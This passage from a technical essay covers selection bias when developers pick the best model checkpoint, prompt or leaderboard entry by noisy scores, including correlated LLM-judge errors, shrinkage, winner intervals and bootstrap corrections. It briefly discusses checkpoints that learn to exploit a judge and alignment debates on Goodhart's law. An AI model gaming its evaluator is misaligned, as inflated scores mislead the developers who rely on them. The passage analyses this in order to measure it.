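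| Hard choice, one split | 121 of 176 | 126 of 176 |
| Hard choice, ten splits | 135 of 176 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 167 of 176 | 165 of 176 |

Under the first standard, reporting the highest score often makes a tuned system look better than the default when it is worse, but under the second, this practice does as well as SIREN. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the developer plans to release.

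SIREN evaluates a rule that picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights, rather than a single chosen model. In these experiments τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scored 10 points higher than another received only about 10% more weight. SIREN's result is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist. With the 20 checkpoints from the earlier example, the rule's expected lead over the average checkpoint would be about 0.01 points, compared with 0.42 points for picking the checkpoint that scores best on 100 prompts.

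On the law questions, the Qwen3 model scored 35.9% with its default prompt. After a small random search, the best candidate scored 36.4%, but SIREN's estimate was 31.7%. Luck can't explain most of that gap, because even with ten equally good candidates and independent noise, the top score would be only about 2.3 points too high. The shortlist evidently contained some poor prompts that a developer would never release. Choosing the top candidate on repeated splits gave a held-out score of 35.9%, the same as the default. A developer who releases the top candidate would therefore see no measurable change from the search, although SIREN's estimate implies a loss of about 4 points.

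In other cases the methods were closer. On mathematics, the default prompt for Yi-1.5 scored 19.6%. MIPROv2's best candidate at the second-lowest budget scored 21.4%, the held-out score from repeated hard choices was 21.1%, and SIREN's estimate was 19.3%. Only SIREN's estimate fell below the default prompt's score, so a developer's conclusion would again depend on whether they planned to release the top candidate.

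The second column of the table also makes the highest score look more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues treated the scores on the full set of questions as the true values, so their comparison can't detect luck in those scores. If ten candidates were equally good and shared half of their noise variance, that luck would still add about 1.4 points to the highest score.

SIREN's guarantee also applies only to the given shortlist, and a new search might produce a better or worse one. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues ran nested cross-validation for Qwen3 on the law questions, repeating the whole search 20 times. SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points above the result of the same soft rule on the outer test questions. The top candidate scored 0.35 points higher than the soft rule. These gaps are small, but a test of one model on one subject isn't enough to show that the methods are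 interchangeable. A developer who will release a single checkpoint gets a more relevant number by scoring that checkpoint on held-out prompts.

### Problems that affect both halves

A random split gives an unbiased score only if luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, which may not hold when items are related. Suppose the 200 prompts consist of 100 pairs, and the judge gives both prompts in a pair the same grade. A random split separates about half of the pairs. When a pair is separated, a checkpoint that gets a lucky grade on the selection prompt gets the same grade on the held-out one, so the winner's held-out score is about 3.3 points too high on average.

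The same problem arises when several questions concern one document, or when many prompts come from one user. The developer can avoid it by keeping each group of related items on the same side of the split. The score is then unbiased, though noisier than a score from 100 unrelated prompts.

The selection half and the reporting half also come from the same source. If the prompts in that source are short and polite but users write long and confused ones, the held-out score measures performance on the wrong population, even if the developer kept the halves carefully separate. Holding out an entire topic or a later month of user requests gives some idea of how the checkpoint handles unfamiliar inputs. How useful that test is depends on how closely the held-out group resembles the inputs the model will receive.

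Splitting the data by items also leaves the judge's bias in the score, as the earlier example of two models with the same flaw showed. Suppose the judge's bias varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to quality. If a developer picks the best of 20 checkpoints on 100 prompts, the winner's bias will be about 1.5 points above average, and all of that excess will remain in its score when the same judge grades it on fresh prompts.

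### Splitting by evaluator

To remove that bias from the report, the developer has to change the judge as well as the prompts. A second judge, not used in training or selection, scores the selected model and a baseline model on the held-out set.

This works if the two evaluators' errors differ. Let ρ be the correlation between their biases across checkpoints, and suppose both biases vary by the same amount. The winner's bias under the second evaluator is then on average ρ times its bias under the first:

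| Correlation between the biases (ρ) | Overstatement left in the held-out score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 1.5 points |

Language models used as judges rarely make errors independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

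*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, averaging 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of these shared mistakes came from judges answering "contradiction" too often.

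Both studies count errors on individual items, so neither measures ρ directly. The correlation across whole checkpoints could be higher or lower. If both judges give higher scores to a confident style that only some checkpoints have, ρ could be close to 1 even though the judges often disagree on single answers.

Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges and decision models, another kind of automated grader, make correlated errors. LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The cause could be shared training data, unstated grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference grades, and the paper's data can't distinguish between them.

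The second judge should also differ from the candidates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The paper recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, on questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share.

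Errors in answer keys, automated code tests and human ratings are more likely to differ from those of an LLM judge. Human ratings cost much less for reporting than for selection. Rating 20 checkpoints on 100 prompts takes 2,000 ratings, but rating only the winner and a baseline takes 200. If the developer switches to the runner-up because the winner's ratings are disappointing, those ratings have been used for selection, and the runner-up needs to be rated on new prompts.

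## Shrinking scores and correcting the winner's score

Held-out prompts and second evaluators require extra data, grades or people's time. A developer who has only the original scores can still correct them by calculation. Shrinkage moves each score towards the group average in proportion to the score's unreliability. Other methods lower only the winner's score, or put an interval around it.

### The Bayesian correction

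Suppose, as before, that true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation e. Before any testing, the best guess for a checkpoint's quality is μ, and the variance of that guess is s². The score S is a second estimate of the same quality, with variance e². The most accurate way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

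corrected score = (μ/s² + S/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²e² and rearranging gives

corrected score = μ + h² × (S − μ)

where h² is the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). Statisticians call this the posterior mean. It is the average true quality of all the checkpoints that would get the score S.

With 20 checkpoints, 200 prompts and a reliability of 0.1, shrinking lowers the winner's typical score from 80.9% to 75.6%, which is its expected true pass rate. It raises a score of 70% to 74.5%, so the gap between the two checkpoints falls from 10.9 points to 1.1.

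### Estimating the reliability

To use the formula, the developer has to estimate h² from the scores. As in Jordan's study of image classifiers, the developer can estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance.

When all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the relevant noise is the private part, which the developer can get from the individual grades:

1. Calculate each checkpoint's pass rate, and the variance of the 20 pass rates.
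2. From each grade, subtract that checkpoint's pass rate and that prompt's pass rate, then add the overall pass rate. The remainder is what neither the checkpoint nor the prompt explains.
3. Square the remainders, add them up and divide by 19 × 199. Dividing again by 200 gives the noise variance of one pass rate.
4. Subtract this from the variance in step 1 to get s², and divide s² by the variance in step 1 to get h².

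If the pass rates have a variance of 12 and the noise variance is 9, then s² is 3 and h² is 0.25. Noise shared by all the checkpoints doesn't affect h², but it remains in the group average, so every corrected score will be too high if the prompts happened to be easy.

Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of s². In the running example with independent noise, the true noise variance is 9 and the expected variance of the scores is 10, but the observed variance will typically be off by about 3. In roughly 42% of cases the observed variance will be below 9, making the estimate of s² negative. The usual response is to set the estimate to zero, which gives every checkpoint the same corrected score. In one case in ten, the estimated reliability will be above 0.37. The developer would then treat more than 2.5 points of the winner's lead as real, when on average only about 0.7 would be. Even so,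 the corrected score would be much closer to the truth than the raw score.

With two candidates the estimate is even worse. If each score has 3 points of noise, the scores must differ by more than 4.2 points before the estimate of s² rises above zero. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for correcting the best result of an experiment and identifies this poor estimate as the main weakness of shrinkage when there are few options. The paper adds that shrinkage can lower the winner's score too far if one option really is much better than the rest.

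### Why selection doesn't bias the corrected score

A raw score is unbiased in the sense that repeated tests of one checkpoint would average out to its true quality. That average holds the quality fixed and lets the score vary. But the developer knows the scores and not the qualities, so the corrected score holds the scores fixed and averages over the qualities that could have produced them. Smith and Winkler call the issue one of "proper conditioning", as quoted by a commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

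*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that selection then does no damage. Let w be the chosen candidate and q̂ the corrected score. For any given set of scores, the choice of w is already settled, so the average true quality of w is simply its corrected score. Averaging over all possible sets of scores gives

average of (q_w − q̂_w) = average over scores of (average of q_w given the scores − q̂_w) = 0

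Picking the candidate with the highest corrected score is at least as good on average as picking the one with the highest raw score, because for each set of scores, the candidate with the highest corrected score also has the highest expected quality.

Another commenter on the earlier post objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. The proof rules this out if the assumed distribution of qualities is correct, but otherwise the objection has some merit.

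*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates the point with a puzzle. If the developer assumes that qualities are spread over an enormous range, h² is close to 1 and the corrected scores barely differ from the raw ones. Yet the raw scores are biased after selection, and the corrected ones are supposed to be unbiased. The proof that they are unbiased averages over qualities drawn from the assumed distribution. If checkpoints were that far apart, the best one would nearly always win and there would be almost nothing to correct. If they are close together, the assumption is wrong and the proof doesn't apply.

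For example, a developer who assumes that s is 3 points when it is 1 will use a reliability of 0.5 and report 78.0% for a winner whose expected pass rate is 75.6%. This overstates the pass rate by 2.4 points, compared with 5.3 without shrinking. The post argues that people usually overestimate s because they assume a wide range when they know little.

Several readers of the earlier post also asked where the prior distribution should come from. That is hard to answer for an executive weighing a single unusual investment, but easier for someone judging one of 20 checkpoints from the same run, because the other 19 show roughly how well a checkpoint from that run performs.

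### When shrinkage changes the pick

If every score has normally distributed noise with the same variance and every candidate has the same prior mean, the correction adjusts all the scores by the same rule and keeps their order, so the developer picks the same checkpoint but reports a lower score.

Unequal noise can change the order. In the earlier example, the best of 20 checkpoints tested on 2,000 prompts scored 77.6% on average, and the best of 20 tested on only 50 prompts scored 86.6%. The reliabilities are 0.52 and 0.026, so the corrected scores are

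75 + 0.52 × 2.6 ≈ 76.3%

75 + 0.026 × 11.6 ≈ 75.3%

and the better-tested checkpoint usually wins.

Different prior means can also change the ranking. Suppose one run's checkpoints average 76% and another's 74%, and scores within each run have a reliability of 0.1. A score of 80% from the weaker run is corrected to 74.6%, while a score of 78% from the stronger run is corrected to 76.2%. The run averages are uncertain too, but with ten checkpoints per run, independent noise contributes only about 1 point to each average, compared with 3 points for a single score.

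The same logic applies to the last checkpoint of a run, which Chang and colleagues found hard to beat. If a developer expects, before seeing any scores, that the last checkpoint is half a point better than the others, another checkpoint has to score 4.5 points higher to overtake it.

Hyperparameters and training steps offer a further source of information, because quality usually changes smoothly from one setting to the next. A developer can fit a curve to the scores and pick the setting with the highest fitted value. In this example, the settings are five strengths of the KL penalty, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the curve is a parabola fitted by least squares:

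| Setting | Observed pass rate | Fitted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 73% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 76% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 79% | 75.8% |
| 5 (strongest) | 70% | 71.3% |

Setting 4 has the best score, but the scores of its neighbours suggest that noise raised it, and setting 3 has the best fitted value. With 3 points of independent noise in each score, the noise in the fitted values is between 1.8 and 2.8 points. The fitted value of the chosen setting is still somewhat too high on average, because the same scores determined both the fit and the choice. The method can also be badly wrong if quality drops sharply at some setting, because a parabola smooths over the drop.

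### Tweedie's formula and uneven distributions

The correction so far assumes that true qualities follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that 2 of the 20 training runs failed and have a true pass rate of 55%, while the other 18 are all at 75%. The failures raise the standard deviation of quality to 6 points and the reliability to 0.8. The best of the 18 good models scores about 80.5%, and shrinking towards the average of 73% lowers that only to 79.0%, so nearly three quarters of the overstatement remains. Hu and Tang's formula was too optimistic when a few rewritten instructions were disastrous, for the same reason.

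Leaving out the obvious failures before estimating the reliability solves this case. Tweedie's formula is more general, because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of quality. If the noise is normal with standard deviation e, and f(S) is the density of scores across all candidates, then

corrected score = S + e² × (slope of ln f at S)

The slope measures how quickly scores become rarer. Where the density falls steeply, many more candidates have true qualities just below S than just above it, so a candidate that scored S was probably lucky, and the correction is large. For a normal distribution of scores, the slope is −(S − μ)/(s² + e²), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. In the example with failed runs, the density around 80% comes almost entirely from the good models, and the formula corrects their scores to 75%.

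It also protects a rare candidate that really is better. Suppose 95% of candidates have a true pass rate of 75% and 5% have a rate of 85%, again with 3 points of noise:

| Observed score | Ordinary shrinkage | Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| 85% | 78.8% | 84.3% |

Ordinary shrinkage puts the first candidate's score too high and the second's much too low. But these figures assume that the developer knows the density exactly. With 20 scores, only one or two may be near the top, too few to estimate a slope. The formula is more practical for a search with hundreds of candidates. Efron (2011) applied it to selection bias, and Xu and colleagues cite that work as one alternative to their own correction.

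### Intervals for the winner

Some methods make assumptions about the noise but not about how quality varies. In *Inference on winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) use the fact that a winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the noise is normal and independent, then, given the runner-up's score, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. Their estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is the true quality for which the observed score would be the median of this cut-off distribution.

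Suppose a checkpoint scores 81% and the noise is 3 points. If the runner-up scores 75%, the estimate is about 80.9%, almost no correction. If the runner-up scores 80.5%, the estimate falls to about 69%, well below the average checkpoint. The calculation treats a narrow winner as a poor candidate that got very lucky, because it does not use the other checkpoints' scores to estimate typical quality. The intervals have the same problem and can become infinitely long when the top scores are close.

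Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. It first calculates a wide interval valid for every candidate at once, then repeats the analysis with the winner's quality restricted to that range. Berman and colleagues describe the hybrid's intervals as too conservative in their simulations, but still recommend the hybrid and a method of their own when the options differ moderately.

To have 95% confidence in the intervals for all 20 checkpoints at once, the developer allows each interval a twentieth of the 5% chance of error. With 3 points of noise, this widens the usual margin from 5.9 points to 9.1. The winner's interval is then valid however the developer chose the winner. But a hopeless candidate gets as much of the error allowance as a close rival.

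*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduced the zoom correction to avoid that waste. For each possible set of true qualities, the method draws a range around each candidate's true quality in which its score should fall. If a candidate is far behind the best, its range extends at least half that gap on each side. Its score is very unlikely to fall outside such a wide range, so it uses up almost none of the 5%, and candidates close to the best can have narrower ranges. The method keeps every set of qualities whose ranges contain all the observed scores. The winner's interval runs from the lowest to the highest quality the winner has in any of those sets.

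When one candidate is far ahead, the zoom correction's interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one. The method has no setting to tune, and one version works without knowing how the errors of different candidates are related. It can also list the candidates that might be the best. On Chatbot Arena data, with 90% confidence, it reduced the list of possible best models by win rate from nine to six. When Zrnic and Fithian used scores that adjust for the strength of opponents, the list shrank from two models to one. For image classifiers in the TorchVision library, the list shrank from four models to three on one measure of accuracy and stayed at three on another.

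The six models on the win-rate list include an early version of GPT-3.5 alongside much newer models. That early version drops off the list when the scores adjust for opponents, so its high win rate may reflect the opponents it faced. A better interval for the win rate can't correct for that.

A developer choosing among similar checkpoints will gain little from the zoom correction. In the simple version, the lower end of the winner's interval improves only if some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the standard margin. With 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts, that is 36 points, so only a failed run would trail by enough. The upper end improves with a gap of more than 18 points. The hybrid requires normally distributed errors and an estimate of how they are related, which a developer can calculate from the individual grades. In Zrnic and Fithian's simulations, the two methods gave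 intervals of similar width, but the hybrid's became wider when there were many candidates. Zrnic and Fithian suggest combining the methods by using the zoom correction for the hybrid's first step.

### Correcting a leaderboard by resampling

A bootstrap estimates how misleading a test is by simulating new tests from the data of the old one. Xu and colleagues use a version of it to correct every position on a leaderboard:

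1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, but draw fewer than the benchmark contains. For N tasks they draw N raised to the power 0.9, which is 268 out of 500.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks, and note how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller test is noisier and exaggerates the effect.
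5. Subtract the result from the score of the model in first place, and do the same for the other positions.

An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 tasks with replacement each time. It treats the observed gaps between models as real, but those gaps include noise, so it simulates models that are further apart than the real ones and corrects the winner's score too little. Drawing fewer tasks counters this by making the noise larger relative to the gaps. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, which preserves the errors they share.

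On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point adjustment is an average over the first two positions, and the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction lowers the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest adjustments are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

The same simulated contests show how secure the ranking is. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of them, and the third-placed model in 26%. Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of each model's simulated results, then group neighbouring models into a tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 models. They call the corrected scores, rank ranges and tiers together RULER.

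The size of the top tier depends on choices with no single right answer. It grows to 29 models if the ranges cover 99% of the results, and shrinks to 4 if the method allows results on tasks from the same software project to be correlated. The second change hardly affects the adjustment to the winning score.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But after the correction, the leader's score was still 3.2 points too high on the 50 instruction-following tasks of LiveBench, and it was 1.6 points too low on the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench.

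They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew each model's true score. The second column gives the average overstatement of the winner, and the third the typical (root-mean-square) error:

| Correction | Overstatement left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| RULER's bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
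| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

RULER's bootstrap removes 85% of the average overstatement but only about a fifth of the typical error. It subtracts roughly what an average winner gains from luck, and doesn't measure whether a particular winner was more or less lucky than average. Hu and Tang saw the same pattern when they shrank their loops' reported gains.

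Shrinkage removed only 22% of the overstatement, probably for the same reason as in the example with failed runs. The leaderboard's many weak models make the spread in quality look large and the scores look reliable, even though the few models competing for first place are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues tested one simple form of shrinkage, which fitted a standard bell-like or skewed curve to all 173 models. A form that treated the leaders separately might have done better.

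RULER can also correct too much. When two simulated models had true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18 points. Drawing fewer tasks increases this overcorrection, but it works better when the models are nearly equal. In simulations with 20 models, each with a true score of 75% on 500 tasks, the typical error across all positions was 0.83 points with the default setting. It fell to 0.67 points when the number of tasks drawn was close to the square root of 500. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is closer to this second case, so the default may correct too little.

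### When a correction changes a decision

RULER keeps the models in their original order, and bootstrap corrections in general do not change which model wins. Berman and colleagues ask when correction helps a decision-maker. They distinguish three aims the decision-maker may have: to predict how the chosen option will perform, to estimate how good the best option is, or to lose as little as possible by choosing the wrong one. These aims match the parts of the overstatement described earlier.

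For the third aim, picking the highest raw score worked best in their simulations, while splitting the data led to more wrong choices. For the first two aims, the best method depended on how different the options were. Averaging two held-out halves removed the most bias when the options were nearly equal, and leaving the score uncorrected was best when one was clearly ahead.

They also ran simulations based on data from Optimizely, a company that runs A/B tests on websites. They divided 5,700 visitors among 2 to 10 versions, and about 82% of the simulated changes had no effect. Shrinkage had the lowest typical error with few versions, but bootstrap corrections had lower error with more. The most accurate intervals came from the hybrid method and from Berman and colleagues' own procedure, which first checks whether the leading options look tied and then chooses a cut-off based on the result.

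A correction matters most when the winner has to beat something that wasn't among the candidates, such as the model already in use. Berman and colleagues call this a champion-challenger test. In the earlier example, the current model had a pass rate of 77% and the best new checkpoint scored 80.9%. With a reliability of 0.1, a new checkpoint would need to score 95% for its corrected score to reach 77%.

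That threshold depends heavily on s. If true pass rates vary by 2 points instead of 1, the reliability is about 0.31 and a score of 81.5% is enough, so the winner's 80.9% falls just short. With only 20 scores, the developer's decision may depend on a guess about how much checkpoints differ.

Many corrections also make the estimate noisier as they remove its bias. Berman and colleagues warn that a developer may then be unable to show that a challenger is better even when it is.

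### Errors that are not ordinary noise

Shrinkage keeps the order of equally noisy scores only if the noise is roughly normal. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. The error also has a standard deviation of 1 point in 95% of scores, but a fault in the scoring program raises it to 10 points in the other 5%. A candidate that scores 3 points above average is then probably good, and its corrected score is 1.4 points above average. A candidate that scores 6 points above average has almost certainly benefited from the fault, so its corrected score is only 0.1 points above average. Multiplying every lead by the same reliability would leave the second candidate ahead, but the developer should prefer the first.

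Evaluator bias that differs between candidates gets counted as quality, because the estimate of s² includes all the variance left after subtracting the noise. If the standard deviations of true quality and the judge's bias are 1 and 2 points, the developer will estimate s² as 5. With 200 prompts, the estimated reliability is 0.36 when it should be 0.07. The winner leads by 7.0 points on average, and the developer would count 2.5 of them as real, when only 0.5 are.

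More prompts make this worse, because as the noise falls to zero, the estimated reliability rises to 1 and the correction disappears, while the winner's score is still 3.3 points too high. The zoom correction, the hybrid and RULER have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues state that removing selection bias from a score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

To correct for the bias, the developer needs trusted grades for a range of candidates. Those grades would show how much true quality rises for each point of the judge's score. Among candidates that have learned to exploit the judge, quality may fall as the score rises, in which case the right correction would reverse their ranking.

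### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

AI alignment researchers have argued about how well Bayesian reasoning protects against Goodhart's law. Stuart Armstrong claimed that an AI system could avoid Goodhart's law by assigning probabilities to a range of possible goals instead of pursuing a single measure. Abram Demski had made the narrower claim in *Robust Delegation* that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, the form that produces the optimizer's curse. He withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), where he wrote that Bayes' rule doesn't fully beat even that form.

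The proof that selection doesn't bias corrected scores is still valid, but its premise, that the decision-maker's beliefs match the process that produced the candidates, is disputed. The *AISC team report*, from a project at the research program AI Safety Camp, presents both sides. A system that captured everything it knew about its goal in an ideal set of probabilities would expect its proxy to be too high in some places and correct for this, so it would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed.

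The report then gives reasons why no real system could do this. Prior probabilities are hard to specify, and the exact calculation may be too large to carry out. The best-looking actions also tend to be far from the cases where the designers have data on true value. For these actions, the system depends on its prior beliefs about how reliable the proxy is and has little evidence to correct them.

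The earlier example of a biased judge shows how this can happen with models. Near the starting model, true quality rose by almost 0.9 points for each 1-point rise in the score. A developer who measured that relation carefully, then applied it to a model trained four times as far as the best one, would be extrapolating. Even at twice the best distance, where the score had risen by 8 points, the correction would predict a 7-point gain in quality, when the actual gain was zero. The correction would fail despite sound arithmetic because the developer's data came from a region where the judge was still accurate.

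A defender of the Bayesian approach can answer that anyone who suspects this kind of failure should include that suspicion in the prior. That is right in principle, but including it requires the developer to specify in advance how quickly the judge's accuracy declines, which the developer usually doesn't know.

One reply to Demski's post agrees that Armstrong's proposal alone can't fix regressional or extremal Goodhart, but defends part of it for causal Goodhart, where acting on a measure breaks its link to the goal. Another points out that there are alternatives to maximizing the average over possible goals, such as Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which each possible goal has delegates in proportion to its probability and they negotiate over what to do. Someone choosing a checkpoint with several doubtful judges could similarly look for a checkpoint that gets an acceptable score from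 every judge, even if another has a higher average. That would guard against a model that exploits a flaw in one judge, but not a flaw that all the judges share.

The Bayesian premise is easier to meet for a finished list of checkpoints from one run, because the candidates are similar and the developer can measure the noise and use a held-out set to check whether the corrected scores are right on average. Relying on the premise is much harder to justify when a search keeps producing models unlike any the developer has checked.

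## Testing finalists more and choosing among fewer candidates

Correcting the winner's score usually leaves the same checkpoint in first place. To choose a better model, a developer needs more accurate scores for the candidates that might win, or fewer candidates that could win by luck.

### A short first round and a longer final

Suppose the developer can pay for 4,000 grades. One plan uses them all to score each of the 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts. Another uses half to score each checkpoint on 100 prompts, and the other half to score the top four on 500 fresh prompts.

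As before, the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point around 75% and the noise is independent. The noise with 200 prompts is 3.06 points, unrounded:

| | 200 prompts each | 100 each, then 500 for the top four |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the deciding score | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Winner's real lead over the average checkpoint | 0.58 points | 0.75 points |
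| Overstatement in the winner's deciding score | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |

The first round of the second plan has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the truly best checkpoint reaches the final only about a third of the time. The four finalists are on average just 0.3 points better than the rest. The final adds 0.45 points because it compares only four candidates and measures them much more accurately.

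The developer can publish all four finalists' fresh scores without correction, because the fresh prompts were not used to choose the finalists. But the highest of the four scores is about 1.8 points too high on average, because it is selected for being the highest. The finalists' first-round scores are 5.6 points too high. Ranking the finalists on all 600 prompts improves the choice by about 0.01 points, but makes the winner's combined score 2.4 points too high.

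To report the winner's score without correcting it for selection, the developer has to test the winner a third time, on new prompts. Giving each finalist 450 fresh prompts instead of 500 leaves 200 grades for this test and lowers the winner's expected quality by only 0.02 points.

### Deciding which candidate to test next

Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s for comparing simulated designs, divides a budget more finely. Each trailing candidate gets tests in proportion to

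(noise / gap to the leader)²

If three rivals trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 points and have equal noise, they get tests in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. The leader gets √(16² + 4² + 1²), or about 16.5 on the same scale, because it is compared with every rival.

The rule requires the true gaps, which the developer has to estimate from the scores, updating the estimates after each batch. A good checkpoint that scores poorly by chance in the first batch seems far behind and gets few further prompts, so its estimated score may stay too low.

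In the similar problem of best-arm identification, a gambler tries several slot machines to find the one that pays best. Testing a model on one prompt corresponds to pulling a machine's arm once. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes three versions of the problem, in which the searcher has a fixed budget, continues until reaching a fixed level of confidence, or accepts any candidate within a small margin of the best. The last version suits checkpoints because small differences between them take many prompts to detect. Even if two checkpoints share half of their noise variance, a true difference of 0.1 points would reach two standard errors only after about 750,000 prompts.

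Successive halving is a simple method for a fixed budget. As *Hyperband* (2016) describes it, the developer tests all the candidates equally, discards the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one remains. With 4,000 grades split equally among five rounds, each of the 20 checkpoints would get only 40 prompts in the first round, and the developer would discard the best checkpoint in that round about 39% of the time.

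In hyperparameter searches, the early rounds often use shorter training runs instead of smaller tests. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the method works only if the ranking stays similar from round to round. A setting that learns slowly but finishes well may be discarded too soon, even if the scores are accurate.

Racing methods drop a candidate only when the evidence shows that it is behind. *ABC* (2018) compares such a rule, based on confidence intervals, with successive halving. Both saved a similar amount of time, but relative to a full search, halving lost 2% of accuracy on average and up to 8%, while the interval rule lost 0.24%.

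That advantage depends on some candidates being clearly worse. With 100 prompts each, the 95% interval around a checkpoint's score extends about 8.5 points either way, so a checkpoint has to trail the leader by 17 points before their intervals separate. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the 20 scores is slightly smaller than that. The rule would therefore drop hardly any checkpoints, and the developer would end up testing them all equally.

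Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, tested a rule that never eliminates a model. It scores every model on five items, then repeatedly picks the next model to test, with probability proportional to 1 divided by the model's current rank. They simulated the rule on 290,000 human ratings from 37 comparisons of translation systems, with about 15 systems in each.

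Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement with the full ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and mistakes near the top count most. Testing all systems equally averaged 0.924, and the rank-based rule averaged 0.951. A method that could look up the true ranking before each step also reached 0.951, so a more elaborate rule could have improved little on it. They suggest using their approach to choose checkpoints but didn't test it on any. Checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than rival translation systems, so the early ranks would be less informative.

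Their results also show that uneven testing can hurt selection when the items run from easy to hard. The models with the most tests had answered the hardest items, and the rank-based rule did worse than equal testing (0.849 against 0.873). Estimating each item's difficulty and filling in the missing scores raised the rule's result to 0.903. In the two-stage plan, the developer can avoid the problem by comparing the finalists only with one another, on prompts that all four answered.

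Predicting the missing scores can also reduce testing, but only if the predictions' errors are corrected. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) used older models' results to predict which questions a new model would get right. Its method checks these predictions against real answers to randomly chosen questions and adjusts for the errors. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard search to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than every other method, including making no predictions.

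The developer can also use fewer grades by choosing the prompts that best separate the leading models. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each of 23 datasets. Prompts chosen this way aren't a random sample of what users ask, so the developer shouldn't publish the average score on them as a pass rate.

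### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Neighbouring checkpoints can also help reduce noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied the practice of training small models on different collections of text to decide which collection to use for a large model. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that ranked in the same order with small models as with large ones.

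Scores moved noticeably even at the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. Heineman and colleagues therefore replaced each model's final score with the average score of its last few checkpoints:

| Scores averaged | Decision accuracy over 30 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
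| Small models only | 70.7% |
| Large models only | 69.5% |
| Both | 71.3% |

Averaging gained 2.4 points in total, but part of that came from making the large models' ranking, the standard of comparison, less noisy. Averaging only the small models' scores, which is all a developer can do before training the large model, gained 1.8 points. On a few benchmarks, averaging made decisions slightly worse.

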